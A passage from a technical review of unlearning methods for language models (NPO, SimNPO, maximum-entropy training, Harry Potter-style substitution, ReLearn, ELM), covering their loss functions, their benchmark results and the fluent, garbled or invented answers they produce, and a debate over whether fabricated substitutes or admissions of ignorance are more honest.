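Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from DPO by dropping the preferred answer and keeping the rejected one. Let r be the likelihood of a forget answer under the model in training, divided by its likelihood under a frozen copy of the original. The loss is the average over the forget set of

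(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. The gradient for each example equals the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2r^β / (r^β + 1)

Training starts with r = 1, so W = 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, W drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.002 when it is a thousandth as likely. With β = 0.1, the value in Yuan and colleagues' TOFU experiments, W drops only to 0.89 and 0.67. A small β therefore gives little protection early on, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. Even a modest drop in each token's probability can make an answer a thousandth as likely, because the answer's likelihood is the product of its token probabilities. For a 30-token answer, a drop of about a fifth per token is enough.

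The paper's main theoretical result is that NPO collapses exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The proof is for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes, and assumes that the forget examples are nearly at right angles to each other and that there are no more of them than input dimensions. The distance between the current and starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps, t, under gradient ascent, but under NPO it grows only in proportion to log(1 + c·t), where c is a constant.

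A simplified calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let s be the total drop in an answer's log-likelihood, and suppose that each step of gradient ascent lowers it by 1. NPO multiplies the step by W, which equals 2/(1 + exp(βs)). For large s the steps shrink exponentially, so the total drop grows only logarithmically. Treating training as continuous and setting β to 0.1 gives these figures:

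| Drop in log-likelihood | Steps of gradient ascent | Steps of NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 762 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

NPO is therefore very slow to push the answer's log-probability to extreme values, but the early decline is almost as fast as with gradient ascent. A drop of 10 in the natural log-probability already makes the answer about 22,000 times less likely.

The proof doesn't extend to a language model with many layers, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments on TOFU are consistent with it. Under NPO, the model's predictions moved away from the original model's more slowly and then settled, while under gradient ascent they kept diverging. With a retain loss, NPO answered questions about forgotten authors in fluent sentences with the wrong facts. Strengthening the retain loss, up to a point, even brought the model closer to the retrained reference model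 on the forget set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts that fill them. Parts of the original answer can also survive in these fluent but wrong answers.

SimNPO, which Fan and colleagues introduced as a simpler version of NPO, drops the frozen reference model and divides the log-likelihood by the length of the answer. In its basic form, and leaving out a factor for length, it gives each forget text a weight of 2m^β / (1 + m^β), where m is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Unlike NPO, which starts with full weight on every forget text, SimNPO starts with less weight on texts to which the model already assigns low probability. With β = 2, for example, a text with a mean token probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.90, and one with a mean of 0.1 has a weight of 0.02.

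This difference could matter for collapse, because an improbable answer has little probability left to remove, so pushing it down mainly strengthens the leading alternative. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies DPO in models that process both images and text, finds the squeezing effect when the rejected answers are already improbable, and calls such answers "easy negatives".

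### Damage beyond the forgotten topic

Gu and colleagues tested several of these methods on Zephyr-7B models unlearned on the WMDP biology material. They measured whether each model could follow instructions and how many questions about general world knowledge it answered correctly:

| Model | Instructions followed | Correct world-knowledge answers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 1,591 | 58.5% |
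| GradDiff | 0% | 53 | 42.6% |
| NPO | 0% | 53 | 43.7% |
| SimNPO | 95.4% | 1,332 | 49.5% |
| Maximum entropy with a retain loss | 98.4% | 1,496 | 54.0% |

The GradDiff and NPO models had lost nearly everything in written answers, although on MMLU they look damaged but usable. Two other versions of these methods also scored exactly 53, which is an unlikely coincidence if the score counts facts each model remembered. It may instead reflect a few questions on which the scoring software accepts almost any broken answer.

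Yuan and colleagues saw a similar gap when they made Llama-3-8B forget real people. With NPO and a retain loss, MMLU fell from 63.8% to 53.5%, but the score on TriviaQA, a test of short factual answers, fell from 51.1% to zero. With GradDiff, the TriviaQA score fell to 7.4%. The researchers suspect that TriviaQA scores fell so far because the test's short questions and answers resemble the format of the forget set. If so, the model lost some of its ability to answer in that format, along with the facts.

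SimNPO's advantage on Zephyr-7B did not carry over to a second model, which Gu and colleagues identify as Llama-3-8B in one place and as Qwen3-8B in another. On that model, SimNPO gave 39 correct world-knowledge answers, compared with 1,720 for the original, and followed 0.8% of instructions. NPO gave 519 correct answers and followed 76.4%, and GradDiff gave 505 and followed 89.8%. Gu and colleagues downloaded the gradient-ascent checkpoints instead of training them all under matched settings, so the ranking may reflect differences in learning rate and training length as much as differences in the losses.

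Their entropy measurements give more direct evidence of squeezing. For each multiple-choice biology question, they computed the entropy of the model's first token over the entire vocabulary. It fell sharply after gradient ascent and NPO, consistent with the few very large logits already described, and the favoured tokens were often rare or irrelevant to the question. This narrow preference also helps explain why these models seemed to choose "I don't know" when it was an option. The measurement covers only the first token, so it doesn't show how the distribution changes over a long answer, but a model that starts with such a strong preference could easily repeat itself.

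### Why NPO can collapse with a bounded loss

Gu and colleagues explain NPO's failure by arguing that its loss is as unbounded as gradient ascent's when r becomes small. Their formula doesn't support this. As r approaches zero, so do r^β, log(1 + r^β) and therefore the loss. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 13.9 and can fall by at most that amount. It does grow without limit when r becomes very large, but NPO training moves r in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues state that the loss has a lower bound for any finite β, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) agrees.

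The bound doesn't rule out collapse, however. The loss reaches zero only when the probability of the forget answer is exactly zero, so the updates never stop entirely. For a single example, each update has the same direction as in gradient ascent and concentrates probability in the same way, only in smaller steps. The weight W also depends only on the forget answers, so it doesn't slow training if the model starts to get worse at ordinary English while those answers are still fairly likely. With a small β, much of the damage could happen before W becomes small enough to slow training.

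Yuan and colleagues showed how much NPO depends on this damping. They had a model forget 1% of the TOFU authors per round, using the previous round's model as the reference. Utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds, although forgetting 5% or 10% at once had left it at an acceptable level. When they kept the original model as the reference, utility stabilized. Replacing the reference resets r to 1 at the start of each round, which restores W to full strength however far the model has already moved from the original.

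The optimizer, which converts gradients into weight changes, may also weaken the damping. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses plain gradient descent, where halving the gradient halves the step. Their language-model experiments use AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If W shrinks slowly for all examples, AdamW can restore much of the lost step size. A retain loss should limit this effect, because its gradients keep the running average from shrinking with W. Zhang and colleagues mention this property of AdamW when they vary the balance between the two losses, but don't test whether it contributes to collapse.

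Recording W, the step size and the first-token entropy throughout one NPO run could separate these explanations. If the entropy fell while W was still close to 1, the damping came too late. If it fell after W had become small but while the steps were still large, the optimizer would be the more likely cause.

### Flattening the distribution instead

Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy method gives the model a definite target on forget texts: equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. If P is the model's distribution at some position, U is the uniform distribution and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the loss at that position is

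KL(P‖U) = log K − H(P),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and H(P) is the entropy of P. For Llama-2, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss ranges from 0 to about 10.4. The push disappears when the distribution is flat, so training has a natural end point. The method applies this loss to the tokens of the question as well as the answer, and adds an ordinary retain loss.

In the earlier example, a unit step on the maximum-entropy loss changes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.44, 0.33 and 0.23. The ratio of the two smaller probabilities falls from 1.50 to 1.41, whereas gradient ascent raised it to 1.66. On TOFU, the method kept utility between 0.73 and 0.75 whether the model had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.

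Even so, its answers about forgotten authors are unreadable. After one pass through the forget data, a model still gave the correct occupations of an invented author's parents. After two, its answer began "CTRLpioletotoentertain" and continued with fragments of words and computer code. After later passes, its output mixed Cyrillic, Latin and Chinese characters. This gibberish is roughly what the objective trains for, because a model that gives every token equal probability will rarely produce a sentence.

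How the software picks tokens determines whether a flat distribution produces varied noise. If it samples at random from 32,000 equally likely tokens, a 30-token answer has about a 99% chance of containing no repeated token. If one token instead has a probability of 99% at every step, the answer has about a 74% chance of being that token repeated 30 times. Sampling makes the difference between a flat and a peaked distribution easy to see in the text.

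Always taking the most probable token hides that difference, as it can with RMU, because the top token is chosen whether its lead is tiny or its probability is 99%. This may explain why another of Yuan and colleagues' maximum-entropy answers is a single Cyrillic letter repeated hundreds of times. They also questioned a model with random, untrained weights, which should give all tokens nearly equal probability, and it repeated the Portuguese word "depois" ("afterwards"). A repeated token in a transcript is therefore weak evidence of a peaked distribution unless the reader knows the decoding method.

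*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* proposes flattening only the K highest logits, where K is now a number the developer chooses. It argues that flattening the entire vocabulary is unnecessary and takes too much computation. The argument about computation is not very convincing, since ordinary training already computes a probability for every token, and Yuan and colleagues trained with the full version. Restricting the flattening could still change the kind of text the model produces. The leading candidates are mostly words that fit the context, so sampling among them should produce fewer mixed alphabets and more wrong but recognizable words. If the correct token is among ten equally likely candidates, the model will also still produce it about one time in ten.

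## Generic and invented substitutes

Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of the right answer without specifying what should replace it. A developer can instead choose a replacement for every token and teach it to the model by ordinary training. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried this in *Who's Harry Potter?* to make the chat version of Llama-2-7b forget the Harry Potter novels. The model still answers questions about Harry in good English, but what it says is generic or made up.

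### How the Harry Potter method chooses replacements

Eldan and Russinovich had two objections to gradient ascent. First, most words in a novel depend on ordinary English rather than the plot. When a character says "My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mainly damages the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". Second, where the plot does matter, the next most likely answer often comes from the same books. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a model that can no longer write "Ron" will write "Hermione". They therefore tried to estimate which token a model not trained on the books would predict at each position in the text.

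Their first estimate begins by teaching a copy of the model more about Harry Potter. They trained it further on the novels (2.1 million tokens) and on another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This reinforced model brings up the books with almost no prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example, although nothing in the prompt refers to the novels. A token whose logit rises in the reinforced model probably has something to do with the books, so the method pushes that token down:

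v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Each v is a list of logits. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so tokens whose logits fell or stayed the same keep their original values. Eldan and Russinovich set α, the strength of the push, to 5.

Suppose the original model gives logits of 6, 5 and 4 to "Ron", "a" and "his", and only "Ron" rises in the reinforced model, by 1. Its new logit is 6 − 5 × 1 = 1:

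| Token | Original logit | Reinforced logit | New logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| his | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

Ordinary words become the most likely, and "a" remains 2.7 times as likely as "his". Gradient ascent would have increased that ratio. With α at 1, "Ron" would only have tied with "a".

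The subtraction fails in two situations. If the original model rates "Ron" as slightly more likely than "Hermione" and the reinforced model reverses that order, the formula penalizes "Hermione" and makes "Ron" more likely. If the original model already gives a name a probability close to 1, further training hardly raises the name's logit, which leaves almost nothing to subtract.

The second estimate handles these cases by replacing names. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the books and asked it to list expressions specific to them, each with a generic counterpart. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries, in which Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". The software translates the books with this dictionary and records what the original model predicts at each position in the translated text. After "Jon studies", the model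 might predict "art" or "the sciences", where it would have predicted "magic" after "Harry studies". Training then teaches the model to make the predictions for Jon when it reads Harry's name.

A naive version of this teaches the model to introduce Harry and then have him say "my name is Jon", and early versions produced such inconsistencies. The fix was to exclude each name from the loss after its first appearance in a passage and to lower the logits of its counterpart.

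The full method combines the two estimates by using the predictions on the translated text as the baseline in the formula, subtracting the reinforced model's increases, and taking the token with the highest remaining logit as the label. In one training passage, the label for "Ron" is "her", and the label for "wands" in "They directed their wands" is "gaze". About 150 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on the original text with these labels are enough. The labels mostly fit grammatically, and the loss has a minimum, so training doesn't push the model toward the repeated tokens that gradient ascent produces.

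### What the model wrote about Harry Potter

When asked who Harry Potter is, the fine-tuned model answered that he "is a British actor, writer, and director". It said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". The first answer is a confabulation about a man who doesn't exist, and the second reads like the opening of another children's story.

The change in probabilities suggests how generic labels lead to invented facts. Over 120 training steps, the probability of "magic" after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. But a noun still has to follow a word like "the" or "a", and training has made the right ones unlikely. After "Harry Potter is a", the model probably continues with whatever often follows an English-sounding name in that position.

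Some true material survived unlearning. When Eldan and Russinovich asked for famous fictional schools, the model still listed Hogwarts but said it came from a series called "Harry Hex". A reader who doesn't know the books couldn't tell that the school's name was real and the series title was false.

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the novels. The model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell only from 57.7% to 55.7%. Subtraction alone failed even on the prompt about Harry's best friends. Name replacement alone could reach the same familiarity score, but HellaSwag accuracy then fell to about 54%. Most of the forgetting seems to come from replacing names, while subtraction limits the damage to other abilities.

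Gandikota and colleagues later gave the published model four-option questions about Harry Potter. It answered 58.6% correctly, compared with 66.4% for the original model, so it kept about four-fifths of the original's advantage over guessing. ELM lowered the score to 38.3%. The Harry Potter method preserved fluency, with a reverse perplexity of 3.4 against 3.6 for the original. But the model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 43.1%, so general damage may explain part of the small drop on Harry Potter questions.

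The two tests probably disagree because a completion prompt requires the model to supply a name, while a multiple-choice question already contains the right name and the model only has to favour the matching letter. Fine-tuning changed which words follow names in running text, but the training labels did little to change which letter the model favours. A made-up answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the real one. Eldan and Russinovich anticipated that their prompts might miss some remaining knowledge, and they released the model so that others could look for it.

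### Averaging over many replacement names

Using a single replacement name can teach a model false facts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, use the example of Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian. To make a model forget where he was born, they replace his name with another person's, record the model's predictions and train it to give those predictions for Wattenbach. If the other person is well known, the model may learn to give that person's birthplace as Wattenbach's.

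Their solution is to average the predictions over several names. They derive it from a thought experiment in which Wattenbach could have been anyone. Let x be the text so far, Y the next token and e one possible set of facts about him. The target is

p(Y | do(x)) = Σₑ p(Y | x, e)·p(e),

where "do" means that x is fixed without letting it carry information about which facts are true. The sum can't cover every possible life, so each replacement name stands for one set of facts. The method also tells the model to use the replacement person's facts, and afterwards moves any probability on that person's name back to Wattenbach's. The second step removes the "my name is Jon" problem without the special rules of the earlier method.

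Liu and colleagues found that averaging was essential for reducing hallucinations. To see why it may help, suppose that for each of ten replacement names, the model assigns 60% probability to a different wrong town and 25% to "a", as in "a small town". After averaging, each town has 6% and "a" still has 25%, so a model that always takes the most probable token will write something vague. But if the software samples at random, it will still pick a wrong town 60% of the time, because averaging lowers the probability of each wrong town without lowering their total.

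### Training on vague answers

ReLearn, a method from Xu and colleagues, substitutes whole answers rather than single tokens. Another language model rewrites each question in the forget set in four ways: with different wording, with added context, with typing errors and with a changed logical form. It then writes a new answer to each version. Each answer must leave out the original information, stay relevant to the question and introduce no new sensitive details. A further check sends back any answer that does introduce such details.

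One replacement answer to a question about the email address of Isabella Marquez, an invented person, is that she can be reached through an electronic messaging system with a standard address format. The method also cuts some answers in half to make sentence-completion exercises, so that forgetting doesn't depend on the question format. It then mixes in an equal amount of general question-and-answer data. Training uses the ordinary loss on all of this, plus two retain losses.

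The table gives results for Llama-2-7b on KnowUnDo, the dataset of invented people used in the gradient ascent tests. Forgetting and retention scores range from 0 to 1. GPT-4o rated the fluency and relevance of answers about the forgotten people from 1 to 5.

| Method | Forgetting | Retention | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
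| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| NPO, Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 0.82 | 0.35 | 4.65 | 3.49 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |

ReLearn forgets somewhat less than gradient ascent, which gets a perfect score. But a model can easily get that score with an answer that consists of the word "at". In the fourth row, NPO also stays fluent with a different retain loss, so ReLearn's clearest advantage over that version is in what it retains. Three volunteers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them, and they agreed with GPT-4o on the main contrast. They gave ReLearn 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency, compared with 1.04 and 1.02 for gradient ascent.

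The forgetting score doesn't distinguish vague answers from invented ones. An answer counts as forgotten if it covers less than 30% of the key details in the original answer, or if a second model classifies it as contradicting the original. A made-up street address and a remark about "communication channels" would both count as forgotten. The relevance rating is supposed to penalize hallucinations, and on TOFU, ReLearn scored 3.55 for relevance, compared with 4.76 for fluency.

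Generic and invented answers can be hard to tell apart, as one TOFU example shows. When asked how the fictional novelist Elvin Mammadov had contributed to fiction, the ReLearn model produced praise for "a unique blend of cultural perspectives" and a claim that the work had helped readers appreciate varied storytelling. This could describe thousands of novelists, but it is still a claim about Mammadov, and the model no longer had any basis for it. In another case, the model also invented a detail about someone it was supposed to remember, the fictional author Marco Rossi. It correctly named a literary prize for which he had been nominated, but gave the reason as his mix of historical and psychological horror. The original model's answer had cited his portrayals of historical Italian settings.

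Xu and colleagues' analysis of the models' layers helps explain why ReLearn answers stay on topic. For the mailing-address prompt that led the NPO model to produce "at", words such as "address" and "located" remained prominent in the ReLearn model's middle and later layers. The ReLearn model still processes the topic of the question but has learned to answer without details.

### Whether substitution works for hazardous subjects

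A novel suits this approach because so much of its content depends on names. If a developer replaces Hogwarts and Quidditch, little remains that is specific to the books. Technical knowledge depends less on names. In the earlier baking example, a developer could replace "yeast" with "powder" throughout a recipe, but "leave it somewhere warm for an hour until it doubles in size" would survive, and that is much of what a baker needs to know. Eldan and Russinovich raise the same doubt about non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and contains ideas that a dictionary of names would not capture.

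A counterpart from the same category can also lead the model to give true facts about the counterpart under the target's name. If the developer replaces "sourdough" with "brioche", for example, the model's predictions may be a correct recipe for brioche. This is harmless for a fictional school or a historian's birthplace. In virology, however, the nearest counterpart of one dangerous virus is another, and a model trained on the second virus's properties could repeat hazardous information under the wrong name. Liu and colleagues' derivation also assumes that knowledge about everything except the target stays fixed, which is reasonable for one person but hard to apply to a field whose facts depend on one another.

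Subtracting a reinforced model's logits doesn't require names, so a developer could in principle use it on a collection of virology papers. But this was the weaker half of the Harry Potter method, and it would also penalize any technical vocabulary that became more likely during the extra training, including terms needed in ordinary medicine.

ReLearn doesn't need the dictionary, because a language model can write a vague answer to almost any question. KnowUnDo and TOFU consist of fixed lists of questions about invented people, so the developer knows exactly which details to remove. No such list exists for virology, and a model that has learned vague answers to several thousand questions may still answer a new one correctly. Xu and colleagues didn't test ReLearn on hazardous knowledge.

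O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried something close to substitution on a real hazard. Their main method is to filter text related to biological threats out of the training data before training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They also trained on synthetic documents containing incorrect information about the subject and found no compelling gain over filtering alone. This result counts only moderately against substitution, because a filtered model has little hazardous knowledge to overwrite. Whether false documents could displace facts a model has already learned is a separate question.

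Gu and colleagues go further, arguing that substitution depends on a narrow structure of names and entities and doesn't naturally extend to WMDP. Their experiments don't test this claim, because none of the nine methods they tried works by substitution. The difficulties with names support the claim for the Harry Potter method, but less clearly for ReLearn.

### The dispute over invented answers

Even if substitution removed hazardous knowledge completely, researchers would disagree about whether the substitute answers were acceptable. Gu and colleagues consider it dishonest for a model to fabricate something in place of the forgotten content. They apply this standard to the Harry Potter method, whose substitutes they call "more misleading than explicit uncertainty" for users. A user may believe a fluent but false description of a withdrawn painkiller, but could look elsewhere if the model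 answered "I don't know."

This position assumes that the effect on the user is what matters, that most users ask in good faith, and that the model's admission of ignorance would be true. The masked knowledge in Gu and colleagues' own experiments shows that the last assumption isn't guaranteed. A false admission of ignorance misleads the user about the model, though not about the painkiller. It is plausible that invented answers mislead people more, but Gu and colleagues didn't test this on users.

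Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) defend the opposite view in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. Their method resembles the reinforced-model step, but subtracts weights instead of logits. They fine-tune a model on the forget set alone, measure how much each weight changes, and subtract that change from the model that should forget. Weights that matter more for the retain set change less. On TOFU, the edited models write readable answers about forgotten authors, some of them false. A classifier gave one version's answers an average probability of 0.915 of not being gibberish, compared with 0.894 for the retrained reference model.

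Cai and colleagues consider such answers acceptable under the usual standard. They treat unlearning mainly as a privacy task that should bring the model close to the retrained reference model, which may also invent answers. By that standard, a false answer doesn't show that unlearning has failed, and the earlier fine-tuning may be what taught the model to hallucinate. Their main measure of forgetting reflects this view by comparing how much probability the two models give to wrong answers relative to right ones, so answering "I don't know" doesn't improve a model's score.

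The first of this argument's two assumptions is that the reference model invents answers, as Yuan and colleagues found it did for most of its answers on TOFU. But TOFU consists of 4,000 questions about authors, each with a confident answer, and fine-tuning on it probably teaches a model to answer any question about an author whether or not it knows the facts. A reference model trained to admit when it doesn't know something might decline instead. For biology, researchers could check this on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which are unusually close to a retrained reference. However, those models have had no formal instruction tuning and would need it before their answers could be used to represent a chatbot's.

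The other assumption is that unlearning should copy the reference model's answers as well as its lack of knowledge. Liu and colleagues don't accept this, and require that an unlearned model not fabricate facts about the target. They report that one setting of their method involves a trade-off between closeness to the retrained model and criteria such as this one, so a developer may have to choose between the two standards.

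Lu and colleagues' concern about exposing deletion requests is a reason to match the reference model when the data is private. Even then, an invented biography may attach false claims to a real person. The case for matching the reference model is weaker for hazardous knowledge. A wrong answer may hinder someone planning an attack, but a refusal also withholds the information, without giving a pharmacist or a student a false account of a dangerous substance. Cai and colleagues themselves call refusing without misleading users a promising direction. They suggest adding a second weight edit, learned from "I don't know" answers, or reducing the original model's hallucinations before unlearning.

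## Fluent text without the knowledge: Erasure of Language Memory

ELM uses the original model to predict how a novice and an expert would each continue a passage, and trains the model to write more like the novice. It doesn't need the dictionary of names that the Harry Potter method depends on, or the second language model that ReLearn uses to write a vague answer to each question. On their project page, Gandikota and colleagues say that a model prompted about an erased subject should act "like it has never heard of it" rather than write gibberish.

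### Telling a novice from an expert

The probability that a language model gives to a text depends on what comes before it. A sentence about yeast becomes more likely after the prefix "You are an expert in baking" and less likely after a similar prefix about a novice. A developer can therefore use the model as a classifier, because a text that is much more probable after the expert prefix than after the novice prefix probably reflects expert knowledge.

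Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. For a text x,

P(novice | x) / P(expert | x) = [P(x | novice) / P(x | expert)] · [P(novice) / P(expert)].

The last fraction compares how common novices and experts are before anyone has read the text, so it is the same for every x. ELM's target multiplies the original probability of x by the left side of this equation, raised to a power η that sets the strength of the push. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one removes the constant fraction and leaves

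P*(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | novice) / P(x | expert))^η.

All three probabilities on the right come from the original model, which is run once without a prefix, once with the novice prefix and once with the expert prefix. In logarithms, the formula adds η times the novice's log-probability and subtracts η times the expert's. Eldan and Russinovich similarly subtracted a reinforced model's logits, but they trained that model further on the novels, whereas this method adds a sentence to the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues adapted their formula from classifier-free guidance, a technique that makes image generators follow a prompt more closely.

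Suppose the text so far is "Dough rises because of the", and only three tokens can follow:

| Token | Original | Novice | Expert | Novice ÷ expert | Target, η = 1 | Target, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yeast | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| heat | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.33 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| weather | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

With η at 1, the most likely token is "heat", which is also the novice's first choice. With η at 3, it is "weather", which the original model gave only 10%. As η grows, the original probabilities matter less, and the token with the highest ratio becomes the most likely. That token best distinguishes a novice from an expert, but it needn't be the one a novice would usually write. A large η therefore trains the model to exaggerate a novice's writing rather than match it.

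Gandikota and colleagues used an η of 500. If their software applied that number directly to the probabilities, a token whose ratio was just 1% higher than another's would have its probability relative to the other token multiplied by about 145. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token would then often be a rare one that makes no sense in context. Since ELM models write readable text, the software may scale η down or consider only the more likely tokens. The value 500 alone is therefore a poor guide to how far the real target is from the original distribution.

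### Three losses and a small update

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the trained model's probabilities, averaged over the forget texts:

erase loss = −Σᵢ P*ᵢ log pᵢ

The loss reaches its minimum when p equals P*, so unlike gradient ascent, it has a natural end point. It also specifies where the probability should go. In the baking example, the first training step with η = 1 changes the logit of "yeast" by −0.51, "heat" by +0.27 and "weather" by +0.24. The model in training receives the forget texts without either prefix, so it learns to write like a novice without being instructed to.

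The retain loss is the same calculation on the retain texts, with the original model's probabilities as the target. A fluency loss covers text that the original model generates under the novice push. The total is a weighted sum of the three losses:

total loss = λ₁ · erase + λ₂ · retain + λ₃ · fluency

The biology forget set contained 5,000 passages of at most 700 characters from the WMDP papers. The cybersecurity set contained 1,000 passages of similar length.

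ELM uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, which Gandikota and colleagues chose, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they contain only 32,768. The update applies to layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, where it removed knowledge more effectively than in later layers. Ranks above 4 brought no clear benefit.

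When Gandikota and colleagues trained the same layers without the rank limit, the biology score fell to 25.4%, about 4 points lower than with LoRA. But MMLU fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with LoRA, and the MT-Bench conversation score fell to 3.4, compared with 7.1. A low rank limits how training can change the model, which seems to protect abilities the losses don't measure.

RMU changes nearly the same layers but calculates its loss from the activations of layer 7. ELM calculates its loss from the final probabilities, so training adjusts the early layers until the unchanged later layers produce the novice's distribution. The later layers therefore receive activations that they can turn into words.

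### Fluency training

The erase loss corrects the model's predictions one token at a time in passages written by experts. But when the model answers a question, it continues from its own novice-like text, which the erase loss never trains it on. This may be why smaller ELM models trained without the fluency loss write gibberish on the erased subject.

The original model creates the missing training text by continuing a forget passage one token at a time, drawing each token from the novice-weighted target. The model in training then takes the passage and its continuation as input. The loss covers only the continuation, so the model learns to respond to expert text without learning to reproduce it.

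Gandikota and colleagues also insert a sentence between the passage and the continuation. They vary the wording, but use it to call the concept harmful and suggest, "Let's change the topic to something more fun and interesting". The original model continues from there, which makes the responses more consistent.

This step conflicts with the stated goal. The paper describes the ideal as a model whose original training never included the concept, then adds the sentence so that the model will acknowledge the concept and suggest another topic. But a model never trained on a subject would have no basis for calling it harmful. The target formula doesn't require this conflict, and Gandikota and colleagues note that developers can change the model's behaviour by changing the prompt. A sentence such as "I don't know much about this" would fit the goal better.

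### How much ELM removes

On Zephyr-7B, ELM lowered the biology score from 64.4% to 29.7%, which removed about 88% of the model's advantage over guessing, and MMLU fell from 58.5% to 56.6%. The score on the Harry Potter questions fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, which removed about 68% of the advantage, and MMLU fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. The knowledge dropped suddenly about halfway through training and then declined slowly, and biology took longer to remove than cybersecurity.

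Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had less success with ELM in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. When they ran it on Llama3-8B-Instruct with the WMDP biology texts, the biology score fell only from 71.0% to 56.7%, while Gandikota and colleagues had brought the same model down to 32.2%. With RMU, Zhu and colleagues got the lower score, 27.8% compared with 46.2% for Gandikota and colleagues.

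Differences in tuning probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues had needed to set RMU's scale c to 300 for Yi-34B, but Gandikota and colleagues kept it at 6.5 for every model and took their other RMU settings for Llama3-8B-Instruct from a search on the base model. Zhu and colleagues searched over settings for each method, chose the three with the best balance of forgetting and retained ability, and averaged their results. That criterion can favour a weak setting that does little damage.

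ELM did more damage when it succeeded in removing the knowledge. On Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues lowered the biology score from 67.5% to 32.3%, but the MMLU score also fell from 59.6% to 50.0%, and the score on its college biology section fell from 72.9% to 46.3%. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge some loss on neighbouring subjects, but their own Mistral-7B model still scored 55.4% on MMLU.

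### What ELM models write

In the examples Gandikota and colleagues print, the ELM model answers unrelated questions much as the original model does. Its advice on teaching a biology class is almost the same, and its chocolate cake recipe adds a cup of chocolate chips. Its answer about the moons of Mars names both correctly but gives two incompatible distances for Phobos, one of which seems to be a figure in kilometres mislabelled as miles. A single sampled answer can't show whether unlearning caused the mistake.

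Answers on the erased subjects are readable but strange. Asked what a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus does in cancer, the model suggests asking the experts, then writes "Let's turn our attention to something more fun and carefree". The text moves on to computer viruses and what a "novice writer" might know about them, and ends with the release of a video game. Asked which infection forms abscesses and can relapse after treatment, the model produces a first-person account of living with herpes and attending Alcoholics Anonymous. Another answer is a list of motivational quotations with joking attributions, and one about security software is written in the voice of a self-described hopeless programmer.

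Much of this fits the way ELM builds its target. The two prefixes contrast novices with experts, who differ in writing style as well as knowledge. Web text by novices is more likely to be chatty, personal and self-deprecating, so the ratio favors these habits along with the missing knowledge. The change of subject comes from the fluency training. According to the paper, the loss doesn't cover the inserted sentence, but it does cover the original model's continuations, which may have repeated the sentence's wording.

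The answers are only partly fluent ignorance, because they make some claims about the topic. The Epstein–Barr answer invents the claim that the virus has mutated into a kind of computer virus, though few readers would believe it. The herpes answer correctly states that the virus can stay latent in the body. This doesn't answer the question, but it means some knowledge of infections remains.

Gandikota and colleagues write that the text "sometimes lacks semantic coherence", and suspect that they change the probabilities too aggressively in some cases. This fits the baking example, where a larger η moved the target from a plausible mistake to an odd one. Reverse perplexity can't detect the problem, because a digression about video games is ordinary, predictable English.

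### What a model that never learned the subject writes

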